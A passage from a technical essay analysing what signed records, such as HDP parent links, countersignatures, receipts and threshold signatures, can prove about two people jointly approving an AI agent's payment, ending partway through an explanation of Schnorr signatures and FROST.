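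Countersignatures are the other established method. They exist in the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS), the format behind much signed email, and in COSE, a compact format often used with small devices. In CMS, Ben's countersignature is a signature on the bytes of Alice's signature, so it covers the payment only indirectly. Ben's software can make it without a copy of the payment description. That suits a service that only confirms that a signature existed at a certain time, but it is a weakness in an approval. A company that used CMS countersignatures would have to make sure by other means that Ben saw the payment. Chitra can extend the chain by countersigning Ben's countersignature.

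COSE shows how easily designers can get the coverage wrong. In the 2017 version, a countersignature on a message with a single signer covered the message but not the first signer's signature. If somebody had replaced Alice's signature with another person's on the same message, Ben's countersignature might still have verified. The working group noticed that the standard had described the security properties incorrectly, took countersignatures out of the main specification, and published a corrected form in 2022 that also covers the first signature. HDP's parent link covers even less than the 2017 version, because it leaves out the contents of Alice's record as well as her signature.

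Ben's signature can cover Alice's without showing that he approves the payment. The W3C specification illustrates proof chains with a notary who countersigns a document, and a notary may confirm that Alice signed but have no view on whether the company should pay. With proof chains and countersignatures, as with HDP, the company therefore has to record somewhere that the later signature is an approval.

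## What a bare parent link proves and does not prove

Suppose an auditor has Alice's token (T1), Ben's token (T2) and both issuers' public keys, but no other records. Both signatures verify, and T2's parent link contains "a11c...", the identifier of T1. The auditor can draw two conclusions from the link:

- Somebody who could use the secret key of T2's issuer signed a record containing "a11c...".
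- Nobody has changed the link since, or T2's root signature would no longer verify.

The parent link is useful because it prevents an agent that carries the tokens, or a clerk who tidies the archive years later, from attaching Ben's approval to some other record. But T2's issuer needs only T1's identifier to make the link, and that identifier contains nothing about a payment or a person. The issuer may never have seen the rest of T1.

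### What the auditor might wrongly conclude

The most expensive mistake would be to assume that Alice and Ben approved the same payment. The tokens might contain the following:

```
T1   principal:        Alice
     intent:           "Pay USD 40,000 to supplier S-4471"

T2   principal:        Ben
     intent:           "Pay USD 400,000 to supplier S-4471"
     parent_token_id:  "a11c..."
```

This can happen without any dishonesty. The agent misreads the invoice, asks Alice to approve the payment, then notices the missing zero and asks Ben to approve the corrected amount. The session identifier stays the same because a session covers a piece of work, which can include several versions of a payment. Both tokens are valid and the link matches, but Alice approved only a tenth of the amount Ben approved. In October, Dalugoda accepted that the link alone does not prove that two approvals were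 for the same action.

Comparing the two intents would catch this case, but it isn't a reliable test. Approvers may use their own words, so Alice's token may contain "Pay the Acme invoice" and Ben's "Settle S-4471, USD 400,000" for the same payment. Or both may contain "Pay the Acme invoice" when Acme has sent two invoices.

Some designs do compare a record with its parent. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes a chain of delegations in which each link narrows the scope of the one before, and a verifier rejects the whole chain if any link breaks the narrowing rules. If the scope included a limit on the amount, this check would catch the rise from $40,000 to $400,000. It would accept a fall from $400,000 to $40,000, which is acceptable in delegation, but joint approval requires both people to approve the same amount.

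Ben may not have read T1 either. Perhaps he saw an invoice on his phone and pressed "Approve", and the issuer's server then copied the identifier of the session's latest token into T2. Joint approval doesn't require him to read Alice's record, but sometimes it matters whether he did. If Alice's intent is "Pay S-4471 once Ben has confirmed the bank details", a colleague may mistake Ben's linked approval for that confirmation, although Ben never saw her request.

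*Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026), another individual Internet-Draft, describes a separate signed record of when the software issued a request, when the approver viewed it and when they approved it. A company could then question an approval given two seconds after viewing. This record would be better evidence about Ben than the link is, but only if his screen showed T1. It also wouldn't prove that he read the page, since people do approve pages without reading them.

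The link also runs in only one direction. T1 contains nothing about T2, and Alice's issuer took no part in making the link, so the link is not evidence that Alice knew Ben would be asked, or even that he could be. HDP tokens aren't encrypted, and every agent that handles T1 can read its token identifier and session identifier. Anyone who has both identifiers and runs an issuer can create a token with T1 as its parent. *HDP Agentic Delegation* (Dalugoda, August 2026) recommends session identifiers that are too random to guess. This stops strangers from creating such a token, but not a partner company whose agent has carried T1. To exclude that company's token, the auditor needs a list of accepted issuers and approvers.

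Two linked tokens can come from one person. Both may identify Alice the same way, or one may use "usr_0193" and the other "alice@company.example", because HDP accepts several kinds of identifier and doesn't require linked tokens to use the same kind. If the company uses internal codes, it may later destroy the table that matches them to names, as Dalugoda suggests for privacy. After that, two different codes don't prove that there were two people, since one employee may have had both.

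### Two histories with the same records

The auditor may also assume that Ben's approval adds to Alice's. Consider two things that could have happened at the company:

- Alice approves the payment, and then Ben approves it too. The issuer signs T2 with Ben as principal and T1 as its parent.
- Alice approves the payment, then learns that her brother works for the supplier and hands the decision to Ben. The issuer replaces her record with T2, which has Ben as principal and T1 as its parent.

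A replacement token keeps the old session and scope unless the issuer overrides them, so T2 could be byte-for-byte identical in both histories. The payment has two approvals in the first history and one in the second, so it meets the company's 2-of-3 rule only in the first.

Therefore, no check on T1 and T2 alone can distinguish the two histories, because it would receive the same input in both cases and give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. Checking that T1 still verifies doesn't help, because in HDP a replaced token remains a valid record of what happened under it. The auditor needs either information from outside the two tokens or another field in them.

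If the session identifiers differ, HDP's rules exclude a joint approval, but if they match, both histories remain possible.

### Alice approves twice and passes the March checks

In March, Dalugoda did not yet ask for trusted information about what a link meant. An auditor checked only that each token verified, that the parent link matched and that the session identifiers were the same. None of these checks compared the two principals or the two scopes.

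Suppose Alice approves the $400,000 payment at 09:00. At 14:00 the agent is ready to pay, and its software asks Alice to confirm because the amount is large. She does. The issuer then creates a replacement token, T2, as follows:

1. It gives T2 a new identifier and new times.
2. It copies the session identifier, the principal (Alice) and the scope from T1, as the draft provides by default.
3. It puts T1's identifier in the parent link and signs T2.

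Both tokens are genuine and, with the default lifetime of 24 hours, neither has expired. The parent link and the session identifiers also match, so all three checks pass. A company that relied on these checks would conclude that the approval was joint when one person had pressed a button twice. Nobody forged anything or stole a key. The software copies the session identifier by default, so an ordinary renewal passes the checks unless somebody takes steps to make it fail.

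Requiring different principals and equal scopes would only partly repair the checks. The principal comparison would reject Alice's renewal, and the scope comparison would reject the mismatch between $40,000 and $400,000. But the scope comparison would also reject many real joint approvals, because two people rarely describe a payment in the same words. Neither comparison would detect that Ben had replaced Alice, since in that history the principals differ and the scopes are equal.

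The October version's checks still don't include these comparisons. The fourth check requires trusted information that a link is a joint approval, but the auditor could get that information from an application that had mislabelled Alice's renewal. All four checks would then pass, so an auditor should also compare the people and the payments.

### How the claim changed between March and October

In a March draft, Dalugoda wrote that chaining "provides joint authorization auditably" without a threshold signature, and made the same claim in a paper that month. The draft defined the `parent_token_id` field as the identifier of the token that the new one *supersedes*, but later used the same field for joint approval. An auditor who followed the definition would have concluded that Ben's approval had replaced Alice's.

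In August, Dalugoda kept the claim but acknowledged that the field had two purposes. He advised checking that the parent token was still valid and that nothing had superseded it. This advice is partly circular, because the application can't determine whether T2 supersedes T1 without first determining whether anything has superseded T1, and T2 may be the only candidate.

Relying on expiry can also make a joint approval look like a replacement, for instance if tokens last 24 hours and Ben approves 25 hours after Alice.

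According to the fourth version's change log, the third version introduced explicit retained context for the meaning of a parent link. In October, Dalugoda dropped the word "auditably" and called the missing distinction a "known weakness". Because of this weakness, an auditor without trusted context must now report the relationship as unknown. In August, Dalugoda wrote that a future version "may" add a field for the type of relationship, and by October planned to add it in the next version of the token.

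The token format stayed the same, so a pair of linked tokens from March proves as much as a pair from October. Only Dalugoda's description of what such a pair proves has become more accurate.

The March claim has some merit, because a company could use parent links only for joint approvals and record replacements in some other way. Every link in its archive would then have one meaning. But the auditor would have to learn about this convention from a trusted source and have grounds to believe that the company's software had always followed it. That, too, is outside information, although a single written convention is easier to keep than a separate record for every pair of tokens.

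### A message should say what it means

The fault is old. *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (Abadi and Needham, 1996) collects rules of thumb for designing exchanges of signed and encrypted messages. The first is that the interpretation of every message should depend only on its content. Abadi and Needham suggest testing this by writing down an English sentence that gives the message's meaning.

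For T2, the sentence would be something like "Ben approves the $400,000 payment, and this record has some connection with record a11c...". The auditor needs to know what that connection is, but the sentence leaves it vague. With a signed label, the sentence could end "in addition to the approval in record a11c..." or "in place of the approval in record a11c...".

One of their examples shows what can go wrong when a signed message leaves out a name. In a protocol that Denning and Sacco published in 1981, Alice chooses a new secret key for a private conversation with Ben. She signs the key together with the time, encrypts the result so that only Ben can read it, and sends it to him. The signed part doesn't name Ben, so he can decrypt the message, encrypt the signed part again for Chitra, and send it to her. Chitra finds Alice's valid signature on a recent key and believes that she is starting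 a private conversation with Alice. Ben also knows the key, so he can read what Chitra sends and pose as Alice. Alice can prevent this by signing the names too, as in "this key is for Alice and Ben".

Alice's signature was valid throughout, just as T2's is. In both cases the signed content leaves something out, and the reader has to fill it in and may get it wrong. Abadi and Needham don't claim that following their principles makes a protocol secure, or that breaking them always makes it insecure. An HDP deployment with a good record of what each link means breaks the first principle and can still work.

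Schrock (2026), in *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, finds that several record formats in development for AI agents reserve a place for the human's authorisation, such as an approval reference or a human-override field, but leave its meaning undefined. Schrock proposes a way to fill that place and so has an interest in presenting the gap as common, but HDP's parent link fits the description well.

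### Keeping the meaning beside the tokens or inside them

Until the new field exists, the trusted record of what a link means has to stay outside the tokens. For Alice's and Ben's approvals, it could look like this, though Dalugoda doesn't prescribe a format:

```
{
  "relationship": "joint approval",
  "parent": {"token_id": "a11c...", "issuer_key": "(key 1)",
             "root_signature": "(signature on T1)"},
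  "child":  {"token_id": "be40...", "issuer_key": "(key 2)",
             "root_signature": "(signature on T2)"}
}
```

The application has to protect this record against tampering, for example by signing it. The record includes the issuer keys and root signatures because the identifiers alone could match other tokens. It doesn't need updating when agents add hops.

The company under audit usually writes and keeps this record, which weakens it as evidence. A record written when the issuer signs T2 is still reasonable evidence, but if the company writes it after the auditor has started asking questions, it can call a replacement a joint approval, and the auditor can't disprove that from the tokens. A company that wants to be believed should therefore create the record as soon as the issuer signs T2 and give a copy to somebody who can't later change it, such as the partner company that employs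 Ben.

If the record is missing, an auditor who reports "unknown relationship" can still report that one issuer recorded an approval by Alice and that another recorded an approval by Ben. But the auditor doesn't know whether Alice's approval still counted when the agent paid.

A signed relationship type in the header would be simpler. The label would be stored in the token instead of a separate archive, and the root signature would cover it, so nobody could later change "replacement" to "joint approval". This would not help with tokens already signed, because adding a header field would break their signatures. Companies will have to keep the separate records for those tokens as long as anyone may want to audit them.

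### Linking by identifier and linking by digest

A label would explain how T2 is connected to "a11c...", but the auditor also needs to know which record "a11c..." identifies. Two records could share that identifier if software is faulty or somebody reuses it deliberately. Two honest issuers will practically never choose the same one by chance, because HDP's identifiers contain 122 random bits.

Suppose T1 is Alice's approval of $40,000, and Ben's issuer links T2 to it. Later, a dishonest administrator at Alice's issuer signs a second token with the same identifier, "a11c...", in which she approves $400,000. The administrator then replaces T1 with the new token in the archive. The new token verifies, T2's link matches it, and the amounts now agree. Dalugoda calls a reference by identifier a "substitution point" for this reason. The parent link doesn't specify an issuer either, so a token signed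 with another issuer's key would also match it.

A link by digest would prevent the exchange, because the forged token's digest would differ from the one in T2.

A digest also establishes an order, which an identifier reserved in advance can't do. Nobody can compute the digest of T1 until T1 is complete. If T2's signature covers that digest, T1 existed before the issuer signed T2.

The parent link shows that the data covered by its digest existed by the time Ben approved. If the digest covers only Alice's name and the payment description, her issuer could have signed them a week later. The digest has to include the root signature on T1 to show that the issuer had already signed.

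Even then, the auditor learns only the order. A company that runs both issuers can create a false T1 and then a false T2 on Friday, and date them both Monday. A copy that left the company's control on Monday would be better evidence of the date.

A parent link could use a digest that HDP already contains. In October, Dalugoda described how a store could save space by keeping each token as issued, with no hops, followed by separate entries for later hops. The store files the first entry under its SHA-256 digest, which covers the root signature and doesn't change as the agents work. An auditor with a later copy of T1 that has nine hops would remove the hops, compute the digest and compare it with the link.

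This would also help if the company lost the public key of Alice's issuer. The auditor could no longer verify T1 directly, but could still use T2's signature to confirm that T1 was the record Ben's issuer had referred to. However, as with proof chains, Ben's issuer would have to wait until T1 was finished.

### Signed Git commits

Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to software, uses digest links. Each time a programmer saves a version, Git creates a record called a commit. It contains the author's name, a message, a digest that identifies the files and the digest of the previous commit, which Git also calls the parent. The parent contains the digest of its own parent, and so on back to the first version. If Ben signs a commit, his signature therefore fixes the entire history before it.

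Experienced programmers don't take Ben's signature to mean that he has read that history, let alone approved it. He may have corrected one spelling mistake on top of ten years of other people's work. If Alice's commit just before his contains a security hole, his signature helps to show what she wrote, but it doesn't make him a second approver.

Git also has a counterpart to the two histories of Alice and Ben. Suppose Alice's commit is the latest one and Ben thinks it is a mistake. He can run `git revert`, which creates a new commit that undoes hers. His commit has hers as its parent, just as it would if he had accepted her change and built on it.

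Git records how a revert relates to the earlier commit in the commit message. By default, the message created by `git revert` includes the words "This reverts commit" followed by the digest of the commit it undoes. If Ben signs the new commit, his signature covers those words, but they are ordinary text that he can edit before he signs.

Software projects that require a second person to review changes often add a line such as "Reviewed-by: Chitra" to the commit message. The line clearly identifies Chitra as the reviewer, but if Ben writes it and signs the commit, it is only his report of her review, because she has not signed anything.

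### Whether a label and a digest would be enough

Suppose a future HDP token had both improvements. T2's header might then contain these two fields, whose names are invented here:

```
"parent_digest":   "sha256:9f2c...",
"parent_relation": "joint approval"
```

The table below shows what an auditor could conclude about T1 and T2 from each kind of link, assuming the digest covers T1's root signature.

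| Conclusion | Identifier only | Digest only | Digest and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 is the record that T2's issuer referred to | No | Yes | Yes |
| T1's issuer signed before T2's issuer did | No | Yes | Yes |
| T2 adds to T1 and doesn't replace it | No | No | Yes, if T2's issuer labelled it correctly |
| Both approvals are for the same payment | No | No | T2's issuer claims so |
| Two different people approved | No | No | T2's issuer claims so |
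| Ben read T1 | No | No | No |
| Alice knew about Ben | No | No | No |

The label would help because it distinguishes two histories that no check on today's tokens can tell apart. But T2's issuer supplies the label, and the issuer can be wrong. If the agent misread the invoice and asked Alice about $40,000, the issuer may attach "joint approval" to Ben's token for $400,000 without noticing. The digest then preserves the evidence of the mistake, since nobody can swap T1 for a token with the right amount. Somebody still has to compare the two payments and check the two identifiers against a reliable list of approvers.

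Even a better link between T1 and T2 can't show whether a later token replaced T2. Ben might withdraw his approval on Tuesday, and his issuer could then sign a third token, T3, that replaces T2. If the company deletes T3 or doesn't hand it over, T1 and T2 still look like a complete joint approval, even with a digest and a label. The auditor would need a record from another source, such as the payment service, of which tokens were in force when the payment ran.

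Adding an action digest to each approver's token would fill the most important of these gaps, because the auditor could check directly that Alice and Ben approved the same payee, amount and one-time number. The parent link would also matter much less. If two tokens contain the same action digest and name two different eligible people, the auditor can count two approvals of one payment without a link, provided that neither approval replaced the other and both were still in force.

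## Independent composition: separate approvals bound to one action

Alice's and Ben's approvals don't have to refer to each other if something else ties both to the payment, such as an action digest in both signed records. HDP tokens have no field for this digest, so an application that uses them has to issue a receipt that connects the tokens to the payment.

### Everyone signs the same digest

The payment service writes out the $400,000 payment in canonical form, computes the action digest and sends the request to Alice, Ben and Chitra at the same time. Anyone who approves signs this record:

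```
{"action_digest":"sha256:c81e...","statement":"approve"}
```

Ben has to sign the word "approve" along with the digest. If he signed only the digest, an auditor couldn't tell whether he was approving the payment, rejecting it or confirming that he had received the request.

Approvers don't have to wait for each other, and the record can't fork because no approval refers to another. An extra approval also can't make the record more fragile. If all three people approve and the company later loses Ben's public key, the auditor can still count Alice's and Chitra's approvals.

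The drawback is that somebody can delete Ben's approval, and Alice's approval will not show that it is missing. Under a plain 2-of-3 rule, the worst result is that a properly approved payment looks unapproved. But if the policy includes vetoes, deleting a rejection can make a forbidden payment look approved.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a working design of this kind for a single approver. A gateway that the agent can't reach converts each tool call into a canonical description and displays an approval card made from it. The approver's phone signs the description's digest with a passkey, a signing key stored on the phone. A company could extend this to two people by sending the same description to two phones.

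It would probably have to build the signed record itself. The designers also audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents and connects them to tools. They concluded from reading the programming interfaces that none produces an approval record a third party can verify.

### Counting the approvers

Besides the approvals, the auditor needs the description of the payment that actually ran, the company's rule, and a trusted list of eligible approvers and their public keys as it stood at the time. The count then goes as follows:

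1. Compute the action digest from the description of the payment.
2. Check the list of approvers. If the same public key appears under two names, stop, because nobody can tell whose approval a signature with that key represents.
3. Start with an empty set, S.
4. Take the next approval and look up its public key on the list. If the key isn't there, discard the approval.
5. Verify the signature with that key. If it fails, discard the approval.
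6. Discard the approval unless the signed record contains "approve" and the digest from step 1.
7. Discard the approval if it expired, or the approver withdrew it, before the payment ran.
8. Add the person who holds the key to S. If that person is already in S, nothing changes.
9. Return to step 4 until no approvals are left, then check whether S satisfies the rule.

Suppose the archive contains five approvals for the payment to S-4471:

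| Approval | What the auditor finds | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, laptop key | Valid signature, right digest | {Alice} |
| Alice, phone key | Valid signature, right digest, same person | {Alice} |
| Dev | Key not on the list | {Alice} |
| Ben | Valid signature, but the digest is for a payment to S-4417 | {Alice} |
| Chitra | Valid signature, right digest | {Alice, Chitra} |

The payment has joint approval under the 2-of-3 rule. If Chitra had not signed, S would contain only Alice. A program that counted valid signatures from listed keys would still have found two, both Alice's, and accepted the payment.

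Step 8 catches Alice's second key only if the list connects both keys to her. If she has registered her phone's key under Ben's name, the count will include Ben.

The rule also has to come from a source the auditor trusts, because the number of signatures it requires can depend on the circumstances. In the release rule from *Quantifying Trust*, an AI assistant must sign along with either the human or the underwriter. If the human requests the job without an assistant, the rule treats the assistant's signature as present, so one signature from the human or the underwriter is enough. An auditor who finds only one signature therefore has to check whether an assistant took part.

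### Two counting mistakes in The Update Framework

Software developers have used the same-document method for years. The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for protecting software updates against attackers, including attackers who have stolen some of the signing keys. To limit the damage from a stolen key, it supports roles with several keys and a threshold. A role with a 2-of-3 rule looks like this:

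```
{"keyids": ["key-A", "key-B", "key-C"], "threshold": 2}
```

A user's computer accepts a file from this role only if at least two of the three keys have signed it. A separate signed file, the root file, lists the keys and thresholds. A new version of the root file needs enough signatures to satisfy both the old version's rule and its own. A company could keep its list of approvers in the same way, and an auditor with every version could then trace each change to the list.

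Even specialists have miscounted signatures. GitHub's *Incorrect threshold signature computation in TUF* (2020) describes a fault in the Python version of TUF, which counted signatures separately even when they had the same key identifier. A thief with one valid key could therefore reach the threshold alone by signing several times. The developers fixed this in version 0.12.2.

The Go version had a related fault that let one key count twice if the root file listed it under two identifiers. GitLab's *Go-tuf Improperly handles multiple key IDs for the same public keys* (2022) rates the severity as low because someone must first produce a root file with this error, by accident or on purpose.

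Fuchsia's *Fix a vulnerability in the verification*, which repaired the Go version, includes a test with a comment explaining how this could happen. The root role has a threshold of two, and a malicious Alice persuades Bob to sign a root file with extra identifiers for her only key. From then on, she can reach the threshold without him. According to the comment, Alice may instead be innocent and have simply used an old program, but a thief who steals her key can then reach the threshold alone.

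Comparing identifiers avoids the Python fault but not the Go one. Comparing the keys themselves avoids both, but still counts the keys on Alice's laptop and phone as two signers. TUF's threshold is a number of keys, so a company that uses it for a two-person rule has to list exactly one key per person or add a step that matches keys to people.

### One document with several signatures

Two general-purpose formats can store the approvals together. JSON Web Signature (JWS) is a common format for signed data on the web, and one version of it allows a list of signatures on one payload:

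```
{
  "payload": "(the payment description, encoded)",
  "signatures": [
    {"protected": "(Alice's header)", "signature": "(Alice's)"},
    {"protected": "(Ben's header)",   "signature": "(Ben's)"}
  ]
}
```

Alice's signature covers the payload and her own protected header, which can hold a label for her key. It doesn't cover anything of Ben's. A signer can also have an unprotected header, which no signature covers, so a program shouldn't rely on a name it finds there.

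The JWS standard requires at least one valid signature and lets the application decide whether to require more. A software library may therefore report a document as valid after verifying only one signature. A company that treats this result as joint approval has adopted, probably without noticing, the any-of default that Besanson calls unsafe.

The W3C's Data Integrity specification offers proof sets, in which no proof refers to an earlier one, unlike in a proof chain. Each signature therefore covers the document and its own details but no other signature. The specification suggests proof sets for cases such as a contract, where several parties sign and the order doesn't matter. Its sample procedure verifies every proof, but applications may check only some of them.

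Either format keeps the approvals with a single payment description, but neither has a field for a 2-of-3 rule or checks that the signers are different people, so the company's software still has to count the approvals.

### The Accountability Proof Block

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) adapts the method to AI agents that have been halted. Monitoring software halts an agent when its behaviour drifts too far from a baseline. If the system can't recover by itself, a human decides whether the agent may resume, must not resume, or needs a new baseline. The Accountability Proof Block (APB) is the signed record of that decision.

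When several people must agree, the block has four parts:

- The system's evidence contains digests of the baseline and of the agent's activity record, the amount of drift, the time, a random event identifier and the cause of the halt.
- The decision contains a person's identity, what that person decided, the reasons and the scope.
- The list of signatures pairs each signature with its signer.
- The threshold, k, is the number of signers required.

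All signers sign the same bytes, the canonical evidence followed by the canonical decision, and their devices don't need to coordinate. The block is valid if at least k different registered people have valid signatures. Each of them must have been active at the time of the event, and the event identifier must not have appeared in a block the software has already accepted.

The decision part can name only one person, and Fernandez keeps it unchanged when there are several signers. If it names Alice, Ben signs a statement that she made the decision. He may be approving the action himself or only confirming that she approved it. The protocol counts his signature as an approval, but the signed content doesn't make clear which he meant. A company that borrows the design could remove the name from the shared part and identify each signer only in the list of signatures.

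The main guarantee is that somebody who controls fewer than k of the registered secret keys can't produce a valid block. Every signature that counts requires a different person's key, so a thief with j keys can supply at most j of them without forging an Ed25519 signature. Fernandez acknowledges that the theorems behind this guarantee apply known properties of signatures and are not new mathematics.

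Fernandez describes the result as resistance to compromised *principals*, but the argument is about keys, and one person may control two of them.

Fernandez implemented the design in about 1,200 lines of Python and tested the multi-person version with three registered signers. Each of these seven scenarios ran 1,000 times:

| Signatures supplied | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One valid | 1 | Accepted |
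| Two valid | 2 | Accepted |
| Three valid | 3 | Accepted |
| One valid | 2 | Rejected, too few |
| Two valid | 3 | Rejected, too few |
| One valid, one forged | 2 | Rejected, invalid signature |
| Same signer twice | 2 | Rejected, duplicate signer |

All 7,000 runs gave the expected result. Repeating the runs adds little evidence because the program makes the same checks on fresh data each time. The evidence comes mainly from the choice of scenarios, and no scenario includes one person with two registered keys, which is the harder version of the duplicate test.

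The scenarios also omit the case where the threshold is two and a block has two valid signatures and a forged one. Such a block is valid under Fernandez's definition, because two signatures pass. But if the software rejected the whole block because of one forged signature, anyone who could add one could stop the decision. The counting procedure above avoids this by discarding only the bad approvals.

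In another experiment, the register held a wrong public key for Alice, and the software rejected all 1,000 of her genuine approvals. An attacker who replaced Alice's public key with their own would be more dangerous, because they could sign as her and the signatures would verify. Fernandez's defence is to bar the agent's software from writing to the register and to require an APB for every change to it.

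According to Fernandez, the APB provides accountability but not access control. Someone with a valid key can sign a malicious decision, and the block will still pass verification. The block shows which registered person made the decision, but not whether that person was entitled to make it. An auditor therefore still needs the list of approvers to check whether Ben was eligible. Stolen keys are outside the APB's scope.

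### Connecting separate tokens with a receipt

If Alice and Ben have HDP tokens, their payment descriptions may be in different words, and the auditor has no common digest to compare. The company can instead leave the parent link out of Ben's token and have the payment service sign a receipt such as this one:

```
{
  "action_digest": "sha256:c81e...",
  "session_id": "sess-7f3a91",
  "approvals": [
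    {"token_id": "a11c...", "token_digest": "sha256:51d0..."},
    {"token_id": "be40...", "token_digest": "sha256:e7b2..."}
  ],
  "observed_at": "2026-10-07T14:00:00Z",
  "observer": "payment-service",
  "record_type": "snapshot"
}
```

Dalugoda lists the contents of a receipt that shows which version of a token somebody saw: the token's identifier, its session, the digest of the complete token, the time and the observer. The receipt must also distinguish a snapshot from a final record. The example combines two of these and adds the action digest to identify the payment, a layout that Dalugoda doesn't prescribe.

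*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, uses "receipt" to mean a signed authorisation that the user gives before the agent acts. In HDP the application issues the receipt, so it is only the application's report that Alice and Ben approved, and the auditor still needs their tokens.

Dalugoda requires the receipt to be "authenticated" but doesn't specify how. One method that takes little computation is a message authentication code, a digest that depends on a secret key. Fernandez uses one to protect the log of stored APBs. Anyone who can check such a code has the secret key and can also create one, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had rewritten the receipt. A receipt meant for an outside auditor needs a digital signature.

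### Whether the receipt is as good as a link

Dalugoda claims that composition gives "equivalent evidence" when an authenticated receipt binds both token digests to the task. The natural comparison is with two chained tokens plus the trusted record that identifies their link as a joint approval. The claim depends on three premises about the receipt.

The auditor has to trust whoever signed the receipt. If the payment service mistakenly picks up Alice's token from last month's payment, it will sign an authentic receipt for an approval she never gave. Letting the agent's own software sign the receipt would be worse, because an attacker who controlled the agent could then sign a receipt for the payment they wanted.

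The receipt also has to name the task exactly. "Supplier payments, October" could cover a payment of $40,000 or one of $400,000. The action digest identifies the payment exactly, but not what Alice approved. If her token contains "USD 40,000", a receipt that connects it to the $400,000 payment is wrong, and the auditor can detect the error only by reading the token.

Finally, the company has to keep the receipt. Without it, the auditor has only two separate tokens, which may share a session identifier. Dalugoda accepts that these don't establish joint approval. A bare parent link wouldn't either, though it would lead the auditor from Ben's token to Alice's.

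An append-only log can protect receipts. Nelson requires such a log for user authorisations. Each entry contains the digest of the previous entry and a time from an outside timestamp service, and the agent may not start until the log has confirmed the entry. A company could log HDP receipts in the same way.

Linking the entries doesn't protect the end of the log, however, because removing the newest entries leaves a shorter log with no broken links. Fernandez tried five kinds of tampering on the APB log, including changing, deleting and reordering entries, and the software detected all of them in every trial, but the deletion test removed an entry from the middle. To detect missing entries at the end, somebody outside the company needs a recent copy of the log, or at least the digest of its latest entry.

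If all three premises hold, Dalugoda's claim is right about the main question, whether Alice and Ben jointly approved the payment. With either method, the auditor relies on the application's authenticated record for the answer. The receipt may be more informative because it identifies the payment, while the record that explains a parent link needs to identify only the two tokens and their relationship.

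A parent link shows that Ben's issuer referred to the identifier of Alice's token when it signed Ben's, which a receipt can't show. Losing this evidence matters little if a server copies the identifier automatically. It matters more if Ben works for a partner company and the auditor doubts the payment service, because the link is then the only statement about the connection between the two approvals that doesn't come from the payment service.

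A company that uses composition for every joint approval can reserve parent links for replacements. An auditor who can rely on this convention then knows that each parent link marks a replacement.

### What the digest in the receipt fixes

The digest of a complete HDP token covers the agents' hops as well as the approval, so it changes every time an agent adds a hop. Suppose Alice's token has two hops at 14:00, when the payment service signs the receipt. At 14:01 the agent adds a third hop to record that it has sent the payment. The company archives the three-hop token, whose digest no longer matches the one in the receipt, although nobody has done anything wrong.

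The auditor can remove hops from the end, one at a time, until the digest matches. A token with nine hops has only ten versions to try, including the one with no hops.

If none of them matches, the archive may hold a different branch, created when two agents extended the token at the same time. Two branches can have the same hop count, so Dalugoda allows a receipt to include the count as an aid but not as a substitute for the digest.

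The root signature on Alice's token, by contrast, never changes. If the receipt contains the issuer's public key and the root signature, the auditor can match the receipt to Alice's approval, whatever the agents later add on any branch. But such a receipt doesn't establish what the agents had recorded when the payment service checked the token.

Joint approval depends on what the root signature covers, so that signature is the more convenient reference for counting approvers. The complete digest is more useful in a dispute about the agents, for example if someone suspects that a hop recording a change of payee existed at 14:00 and has since disappeared. An Ed25519 signature is only 64 bytes, so the payment service can easily include both the signature and the digest.

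## Threshold signatures: one signature made by any k of n people

With a threshold signature, the payment service receives one signature and checks it against one public key. Any two of Alice, Ben and Chitra can make that signature with their shares of a secret key, so the service doesn't have to collect approvals and count the people.

### Sharing a secret number among three people

The shares come from a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of the three approvers should be able to recover it. A dealer, somebody they all trust, picks a random number, say 3, and makes it the slope of a line that has height 7 at x = 0:

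```
f(x) = 7 + 3x   (modulo 11)
```

"Modulo 11" means that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts, so 13 becomes 2. The dealer privately gives each approver the height of the line at a different point:

```
Alice    f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
Ben      f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2
Chitra   f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5
```

Two points fix a line, so any two approvers can find its height at x = 0. They multiply each share by a weight and add the results. If one person's point is at x = a and the other's is at x = b, the first has weight b/(b − a) and the second has weight a/(a − b). Every pair arrives at 7:

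```
Alice and Ben      2×10 − 1×2 = 18, which becomes 7
Ben and Chitra     3×2 − 2×5  = −4, which becomes 7
Alice and Chitra   7×10 + 5×5 = 95, which becomes 7
```

Alice's and Chitra's weights start as 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 in arithmetic modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. The weights therefore become 7 and 5.

One share reveals nothing about the secret. Alice knows that the line has height 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer picked the slope at random, so Alice's share doesn't help her guess the secret.

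For a k-of-n rule, the dealer uses k − 1 random numbers instead of one. A 3-of-5 rule, for example, uses a parabola, which takes at least three points to determine. Real keys also use much larger numbers. Ed25519 uses a 76-digit prime instead of 11.

A threshold signature scheme lets Alice and Ben sign the payment while each share of the secret key stays on its owner's device. If they instead used their shares to rebuild the key on a computer, whoever controlled that computer would have the whole key and could sign the next payment without them.

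### FROST: signing without assembling the key

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies one such scheme, FROST. It produces Schnorr signatures, a family closely related to Ed25519, and ordinary Ed25519 software accepts the signatures from one version.

It helps to see first how one person makes a Schnorr signature. B is a fixed, public point on a mathematical curve, and [x]B is the result of adding B to itself until there are x copies. Anyone can compute [x]B from x, but nobody knows a practical way to get back from [x]B to x. The signer's secret key is a number s, and the public key is PK = [s]B. To sign a message, the signer's software does the following:

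```
pick a random number r and use it only once
R = [r]B
c = hash(R, PK, message)
z = r + c·s
```

The signature is the pair (R, z). The verifier recomputes c and accepts the signature if this equation holds:

```
[z]B = R + [c]PK
```

The random number r, called a nonce, hides the secret key. Anyone who learned r could work out s from z.

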